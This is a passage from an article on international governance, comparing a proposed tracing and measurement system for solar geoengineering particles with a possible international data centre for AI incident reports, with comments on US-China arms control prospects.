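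*From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The system would measure the particles' cooling effect and mark them so that samples could be traced to whoever released them. The data would go into a public database, and states would decide how to use the findings. The paper cites IAEA safeguards and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as precedents, but its combination of shared measurements and national judgement is closer to the IMS.

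That combination fits geoengineering better than AI, because any state with the right instruments could measure the particles without the operator's records. However, three of the proposal's four authors work at Stardust Labs and may not be neutral, since the scheme needs purpose-made particles like those in the technical work it builds on.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Lee and Hedlin also expect binding, verifiable agreements between the United States and China to take a long time. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue for regular contact in the meantime.

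An incident data centre wouldn't need an arms control treaty. It could start with countries that already want reports, such as Australia, but it wouldn't be much use without the support of American law. According to Lee and Hedlin, American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers only one.
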